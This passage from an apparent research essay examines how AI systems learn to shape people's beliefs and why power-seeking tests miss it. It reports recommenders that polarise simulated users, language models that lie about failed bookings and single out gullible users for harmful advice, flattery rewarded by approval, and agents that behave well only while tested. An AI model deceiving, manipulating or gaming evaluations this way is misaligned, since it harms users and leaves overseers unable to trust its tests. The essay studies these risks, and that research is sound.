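| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
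| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Each time a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on posts from their own side rose, up to a maximum of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The recommender received a point for each click, and its only inputs were the number of posts it had shown from each source and the number of those the user had clicked on.

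The recommender showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of the session, which revealed what sort of users they were. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For most of the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't usefully change.

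By a rough calculation, the recommender loses about 2.4 clicks if it gives the strong-left user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones. It recovers them over the remaining 22 posts if the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post rises from 40 percent to about 51 percent.

Kasirzadeh and Evans evaluated the trained recommender over 10,000 sessions with each user, and it followed the same three phases with users who were not in its training. However, a crude policy got about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to whichever source had done best. So the extra reward for polarising people was small, but the recommender consistently learned to do it across repeated training runs.

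The simulation is good evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn to increase its reward by changing people's opinions, even if nobody programmed it to do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulated users, so the results aren't evidence of how much real recommenders polarise people.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for language models trained on approval from simulated users. In one task, a booking always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users who believed this gave it better ratings. In another task, only 2 percent of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise them from details of their background, and behaved normally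 with almost everyone else.

### Removing the reason without removing the effect

The redesigned recommender is one example of a more general method. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how we want it to be and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They propose removing any incentive for the agent to influence these beliefs, instead of rewarding it for producing the right ones.

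A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the payoff only if they don't pass through the delicate part, which here is a person's beliefs. To calculate it, the designer replaces her actual beliefs with the ones she would have had if the agent had behaved in some default way. The designer might simulate a trusted policy to find these beliefs, use a rule for how beliefs usually change, or keep her beliefs fixed as they were at the start. If the default is sending the treasurer nothing, her chance of paying is 0.1 in the calculation whether or not the agent sends its message, so making the message more persuasive doesn't raise the calculated payoff.

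Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one unless the person falls in by accident and leaves the short path clear.

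An agent trained this way would have no reason to win the treasurer's trust, but it might still use her trust if it already had it. The method therefore does more to stop an agent from gaining influence than from using the influence it has.

A path-specific objective also doesn't stop the agent from changing beliefs as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested such objectives in another simulated recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

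The local news example can show the same thing if the reader started out clicking on 35 percent of angry posts instead of 10 percent. The redesigned system then predicts 35 clicks from angry posts and 30 from local news, so it shows her angry posts and makes her angrier, although it gains nothing from her anger. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides, but admit that stability is hard to prove.

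Something similar may happen when companies train AI assistants. They often use a preference model, which scores responses by predicting how much people will like them. Like the predicted clicks, this score doesn't depend on how a response later affects a particular user's beliefs. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred a response with the potential to disempower the user, even when one without that potential was available. They suggest this is linked to the above-average ratings that users give such conversations.

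Kasirzadeh and Evans have a more practical objection to freezing people's preferences. Someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would go on seeing very little about it. To avoid this, the designer would have to separate the changes the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, which trains an agent to consider only its immediate reward, including an overseer's judgment of how useful each action will be later. The paper uses the path rule to prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. An adviser trained this way would gain nothing by spending weeks getting the treasurer to rely on it to win later approval. But it would still have an incentive to make the overseer think its present action was good, and the method can't prevent flattery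 that earns immediate approval.

### Who draws the diagram?

Carroll and colleagues object that modellers often can't tell which variables and arrows a diagram should contain. A person's beliefs and preferences may not be fully separable, and an AI system may represent the world in terms that match neither. If a modeller leaves out the reader's opinions and draws a single arrow from posts to clicks, the diagram is still correct about what it includes, but it can't show an incentive to change her opinions.

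Carroll and colleagues also point out that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on an incentive it has, and one that behaves at random could manipulate somebody by chance. This matters less if the aim is to find dangerous training set-ups, since they expect much of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice to come from incentives in training.

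Extra detail distorts incentive diagrams less than it distorts POWER. Adding a log of everything the agent did could make its POWER the same whether or not it won the treasurer's trust. In a diagram, the log would add a variable with no arrow to the payoff, and the path through her trust would remain. Splitting a variable can remove a path, but sometimes that is the right result. If posts affect only a reader's mood and her clicks depend only on her beliefs, a single "state of mind" variable would wrongly suggest an incentive, and splitting it into mood and beliefs would correct the mistake. Leaving out something that matters is a more serious danger, so finding a path through someone's beliefs justifies concern more than finding no path justifies reassurance.

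Experiments can settle some disputes about the arrows in a diagram. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that modellers often just assume a diagram. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, and gives a procedure for identifying agents from data. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes measuring how well a supposed payoff predicts a system's behaviour. If someone measured users' opinions, these methods could help show whether a recommender was responding to its effect on those opinions.

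Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system and doesn't objectively measure the system's goals. An agent might want residents to believe the mayor is honest, to say so in opinion polls, or to believe it only until the election, and the same campaign could fit all three goals. This is a serious problem for anyone inferring a payoff from behaviour, but less so for designers checking a reward they wrote themselves.

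They also object that the standard diagrams describe one agent in an environment with no aims of its own, whereas people being persuaded have aims. A treasurer who suspects that an adviser wants her trust may discount its compliments, and the adviser may then do better to criticise her. Some versions of the diagrams allow for several decision-makers, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, as Rajcic and Søgaard note, and every possible message in a conversation is a decision.

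## What power-seeking tests detect when the goal concerns beliefs

An incentive diagram needs a payoff, but someone testing a trained system often doesn't know the system's goal. Power-seeking tests instead examine behaviour, checking whether the agent gains more power than its task requires, whatever its goal. What a test can detect depends on which kinds of power it counts, and at least one benchmark counts influence over people.

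### Social influence in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 134 text-based games. In each scene the agent reads a description of what is happening and chooses from a list of actions. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain how the benchmark calculates power from labels on the scenes:

power = average over playthroughs of (physical energy + money + well-being + social influence)

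Each term is a total over all scenes in a playthrough. The well-being term covers the agent's influence on how well other characters are doing. For social influence, annotators judged how much direct social influence the player exerts on other characters in the scene and how many characters it affects.

A speech that convinces a crowd that the mayor is honest would therefore add to the agent's power, and a bigger crowd would add more. An order that a hundred soldiers obey would also add to the agent's power, even if it changed nothing they believed. Mujtaba and colleagues also describe the term as effects on the social status of the agent or others. This differs from influence over beliefs, since an anonymous leaflet about the water supply could change what a whole town believes without changing anyone's status.

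The social-influence score includes some belief influence, mixed with authority and status. It also measures influence that the agent exerts, whereas POWER measures what the agent could still do. An agent that permanently convinces a resident loses POWER but would gain social-influence points.

The benchmark scores manipulation and deception separately, as ethical violations. Manipulation means controlling or coercing others for personal gain, for example by blackmail or bribery, and deception includes lies, fraud and misleading omissions. A letter that wins over a duke could count as social influence, and also as deception if it is forged.

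Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games. They trained one by reinforcement learning to score as many game points as possible. Others used Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, with or without an instruction to be good. The table gives each agent's score relative to that of an agent that chose at random.

| Agent | Social influence | Manipulation | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
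| Random choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained to score points | 167 | 167 | 142 |
| Llama 2 | 99 | 100 | 107 |
| Llama 2, told to be good | 84 | 99 | 108 |

The instruction told Llama 2 not to lie and not to be power-hungry. Its social influence fell, but it deceived other characters as much as before, so a tester who measured only power would have seen an improvement and missed the deception. The numbers are rough because the trained agent's scores varied enormously from game to game.

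Mujtaba and colleagues also tried steering the trained agent toward or away from one kind of behaviour at a time. Killing and power-seeking tended to go down when deception and spying went up. They think this is because the games often offer a choice between violence and something milder, such as a lie. Training an agent to avoid power in games like these might therefore make it more deceptive.

The games can't show how persuasive an agent is, because the agent only picks from actions the game's author has written, and the author has already decided who will believe what.

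### Power and manipulation in 2026 evaluations

More recent evaluations mostly treat power-seeking and manipulation as separate subjects. Azarm and colleagues tested models as administrators of a Linux machine. They define power-seeking as attempts to "acquire resources, evade oversight, or resist termination" beyond what the task needs. They credit this definition to Pan and colleagues, but their own five categories of power-seeking don't include social influence.

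Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a language model the company developed, covers influence campaigns under malicious use. Anthropic has two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the lower one if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches the higher one if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and manipulate someone's beliefs over the long term without the person noticing.

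The higher threshold describes belief influence very well, but Anthropic tests whether the model could influence beliefs for a person who asked it to. The test put a version of the model with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms for a campaign lasting several weeks. In one scenario it had to lower turnout for a candidate, and in the other it had to inflame divisions between groups. Its median scores at the hardest level were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the scores were close to the maximum and partly because Claude simulated the targets. Tests on simulated people can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a new belief afterward.

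The fully trained versions of the model refused to take part. This is reassuring about misuse but weak evidence about the model's own goals, because an agent with its own plans for public opinion might also refuse to work on somebody else's. Anthropic examines the model's own conduct separately, in an alignment audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, including whether the model misleads users. An earlier Anthropic risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, also contains a power-seeking evaluation, as part of an assessment of harmful actions the model might take autonomously.

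Two other evaluations deal only with manipulation, and neither defines it in a way that requires the system to gain anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, in contrast to rational persuasion, which relies on evidence the person can examine. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) defines it similarly, as distorting, withholding or arranging information in ways that undermine an informed decision.

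*Cortex* (2026) puts influence and power on a single scale. An AI judge scores a model's answer to a question from 1 to 4 for power-seeking. Answers score higher if they express a desire for more power or acknowledge the value of "the power to influence people or critical decisions". But this measures what a model writes about influence, so a model that has learned to disclaim any interest in power would score 1 regardless of how it treated people in other conversations.

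### Influence without gathering resources

Keeping these subjects apart would matter little if systems that influenced people always gathered resources as well. The experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to lie about failed bookings and to single out vulnerable users, show that they needn't. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Besides the bookings, there were three other kinds of conversation, and all of them were only one or two exchanges long:

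- A user talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs.
- A user wanted advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asked about a political issue in a way that gave away their own opinion.

The model learned to encourage the drug use, to leave out the risks of the harmful act and to agree with extreme political views. It needed no extra money or computers to do this, and it had no reason to resist shutdown, because it could get its reward within a minute or two of conversation.

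The vulnerable users made up 2 percent of those who talked about a personal problem. In the main version of the experiment, their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the model also learned to single them out when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after this training, and with 2 percent of users vulnerable, they showed no difference from the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

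These experiments are strong evidence that training can produce targeted influence that a test for resources would miss. They are much weaker evidence about the model's goals. The training rewarded approval, so the false belief about the booking was useful for getting a better rating, and nothing suggests that the belief was itself a goal. Approval may not have been a goal either, since training could simply have made certain replies more likely. Williams and colleagues examined the model's written reasoning, which usually justified harmful replies as good for the user and sometimes showed a willingness to deceive. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

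Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million of real users' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The true rate of adoption is probably higher, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot that it misled them.

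Some people deferred to the assistant so much that they called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions, or asked whether to shower or eat first. Others asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software development.

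An assistant that people treat like this has a lot of influence over them, but the conversations don't show that it sought any. Users usually asked for the validation or instructions they got, and outright fabrication was rare. An assistant that aimed only to give pleasing answers could produce the same transcripts as one that wanted to make people dependent on it. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, which they compare with a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what she understands about her illness, but this control harms her only if the doctor misuses it.

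### Which goals leave a trace

Whether a test for resources and survival can reveal a goal about beliefs depends on what the goal requires.

Persuading many people, or keeping them persuaded, usually requires resources and continued operation. An agent whose goal is for a whole town to keep believing in its mayor's honesty needs a way to reach the residents and enough time to persuade them, and it has to keep running in case a newspaper changes their minds. In Anthropic's simulated campaigns, the model could create or acquire accounts, but platforms sometimes banned them, so it had to find ways to keep the campaign going. An agent that did this on its own initiative would be gathering resources and evading controls, which ordinary power-seeking tests look for. A system that already talks to millions of people is an exception, because it has its audience from the start and may not need to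 acquire anything.

A goal that an agent can achieve in one conversation may leave no such trace. Suppose an agent wants only that the person it is talking to leaves with a good opinion of the mayor. It already has that person's attention. It might resist a shutdown during the conversation, but a tester would have to threaten one then to find out, because the agent would have no reason to resist once the conversation ended.

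An agent that wants approval is somewhere in between if people approve of it more as they come to rely on it. In Oberman's model, such an adviser has reason to cultivate reliance only if it is patient enough and the relationship lasts long enough. If so, it accumulates users' reliance, which a tester won't see by monitoring bank accounts and server logs. She would have to track the same users' reliance for months. The experiments by Williams and colleagues couldn't show this pattern because the conversations were so short. When they tried training over up to ten steps, it was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

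An agent might also want its developers to believe that it is harmless. This goal is hard to test for because passing the test helps the agent achieve it. If the agent can tell when it is being tested, it has a reason to behave well regardless of what the test counts as power.

### What passing a test is worth

Nobody knows the real figures, but a made-up example shows how much it matters whether a test counts influence over people. Suppose that of 1,000 AI systems, 100 have a goal of shaping people's beliefs, 100 have some other dangerous goal, and 800 are harmless. On a test that ignores influence over people, the belief-shaping systems pass 90 percent of the time, the other dangerous ones 10 percent, and the harmless ones 95 percent. On a test that counts it, the three groups pass 20, 10 and 50 percent of the time.

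| | All systems | Pass when influence is ignored | Pass when influence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-shaping goal | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Other dangerous goal | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless | 800 | 760 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 430 |
| Share with a belief-shaping goal | 10% | 10.5% | 4.7% |

Passing the test that ignores influence is good evidence against dangerous goals that need money and servers. The share of systems with those goals falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent among systems that pass. But the share with belief-shaping goals, which need only talk, rises slightly, from 10 to 10.5 percent, because these systems pass almost as often as harmless ones and the test removes most of the other dangerous systems from the total. A developer who took a pass as evidence that a system had no dangerous goals would therefore be wrong about belief-shaping goals.

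The 90 percent pass rate could also be an average over very different goals. Suppose ten of the 100 belief-shaping systems have goals that require persuading whole populations, and they pass only 45 percent of the time because they tend to gather resources. The other 90 can achieve their goals in a single conversation and pass 95 percent of the time, the same rate as harmless systems. The overall pass rate would still be 90 percent, but about 86 of the 90 systems that pass would be ones that need only a single conversation. The ratio of those systems to harmless ones would be the same after the test as before it.

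Counting influence as power cuts the share of belief-shaping systems among those that pass to 4.7 percent, which is a real improvement, but it also makes half of the harmless systems fail. Of the 570 systems that fail, 400 (about 70 percent) are harmless, compared with 29 percent under the other test. A developer who saw so many harmless systems fail would soon be tempted to ignore the result.

The harmless systems fail the test because useful advice also changes what people believe. A good tutor corrects a student's mistakes, and a good medical assistant may convince a worried man that his headache isn't a tumour. Running the test again wouldn't help much, because a useful adviser would keep failing for the same reason.

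When a behaviour is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of what a detector flags. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a classifier to spot social influence in MACHIAVELLI. It found 87 percent of the actions that involved social influence, but judging from the scores they report, only about 15 percent of the actions it flagged actually involved it. The AI judges in Azarm and colleagues' test also tended to flag too much as power-seeking, until the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions and corrected the results against human ratings.

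### Telling useful advice from belief-shaping

Examining how a system persuades people can reduce the false alarms. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, a tutor who shows a student a proof is persuading her rationally, so a test for manipulation should not flag the tutor. They tried this approach on Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with the model or read cards that favoured one side. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others had a hidden goal but were told not to deceive anyone.

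The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it persuaded them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the two separately. Counting tactics also has a serious limitation as a test of goals, because an agent that wants the town to admire its mayor could clearly present only true, flattering facts and use very few of the tactics on a tester's list.

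A tester could instead change the facts and see whether the advice changes with them. Suppose one version of the test includes an audit that clears the mayor and another includes an audit that finds missing money. A useful adviser should raise residents' opinion of the mayor in the first version and lower it in the second. An agent that wants them to think well of the mayor will try to raise it in both. This test allows an adviser any amount of influence that follows the evidence. It would be less useful where there is no agreed evidence, as with many moral and political questions. An agent that recognised the test could also follow the evidence until the test was over.

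An agent that wants approval is more likely to follow the user than the evidence, so the tester should keep the facts the same and change the user. Williams and colleagues ran a similar test, giving a trained model two nearly identical messages that differed only in the user's character. The model behaved responsibly with the independent user and harmfully with the gullible one. Not every difference is harmful, since a good doctor also speaks differently to a frightened patient, but the medical facts should stay the same.

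The tester also has to include vulnerable users. If they make up 2 percent of all users, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. Even if it includes one or two, their conversations may barely affect the average for the whole group.

Azarm and colleagues' definition counts only what goes beyond the needs of the task, which suggests comparing an assistant's influence with what its task requires. By that comparison, changing the man's mind about his headache would not count as power-seeking by the medical assistant, but discouraging him from seeing a doctor or suggesting that only the assistant understands him would. It is hard to decide how much influence a task requires. A file permission is usually either necessary for a job or not, but nobody can say exactly how much a grieving person ought to trust the chatbot comforting her.

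Asking people later whether they regret what they did would catch some of the harm. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages the assistant had written, because the messages didn't sound like them. But most of the people who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, and people who are still deceived wouldn't report regret.

Whichever comparison a tester uses, they could estimate its pass rates by giving some copies of a model a hidden goal, as Akbulut and colleagues did, leaving other copies as honest advisers, and counting how many of each pass. Azarm and colleagues checked their own test in a similar way by telling models to seek power, and the test detected every case. A goal given in a prompt may be easier to detect than one learned in training, so pass rates found this way would probably overstate how well the test works.

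They would also apply only to the situations tested. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* reports on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including sales, debates and committee meetings, and finds no stable tendency to manipulate across settings. Misrepresenting future actions depended mainly on the rewards for it and on how permissive the user was, while distorting facts depended most on the difficulty of the task. So a model that gave honest advice about a mayor might still mislead a treasurer about an invoice.

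If a better test passed 90 percent of harmless systems and failed the same share of the others as before, 750 of the 1,000 systems would pass, and only 2.7 percent of those would have a belief-shaping goal. Harmless systems would make up about a third of the failures instead of 70 percent. Reducing false alarms therefore makes both passes and failures more informative, even if the test catches no more dangerous systems.
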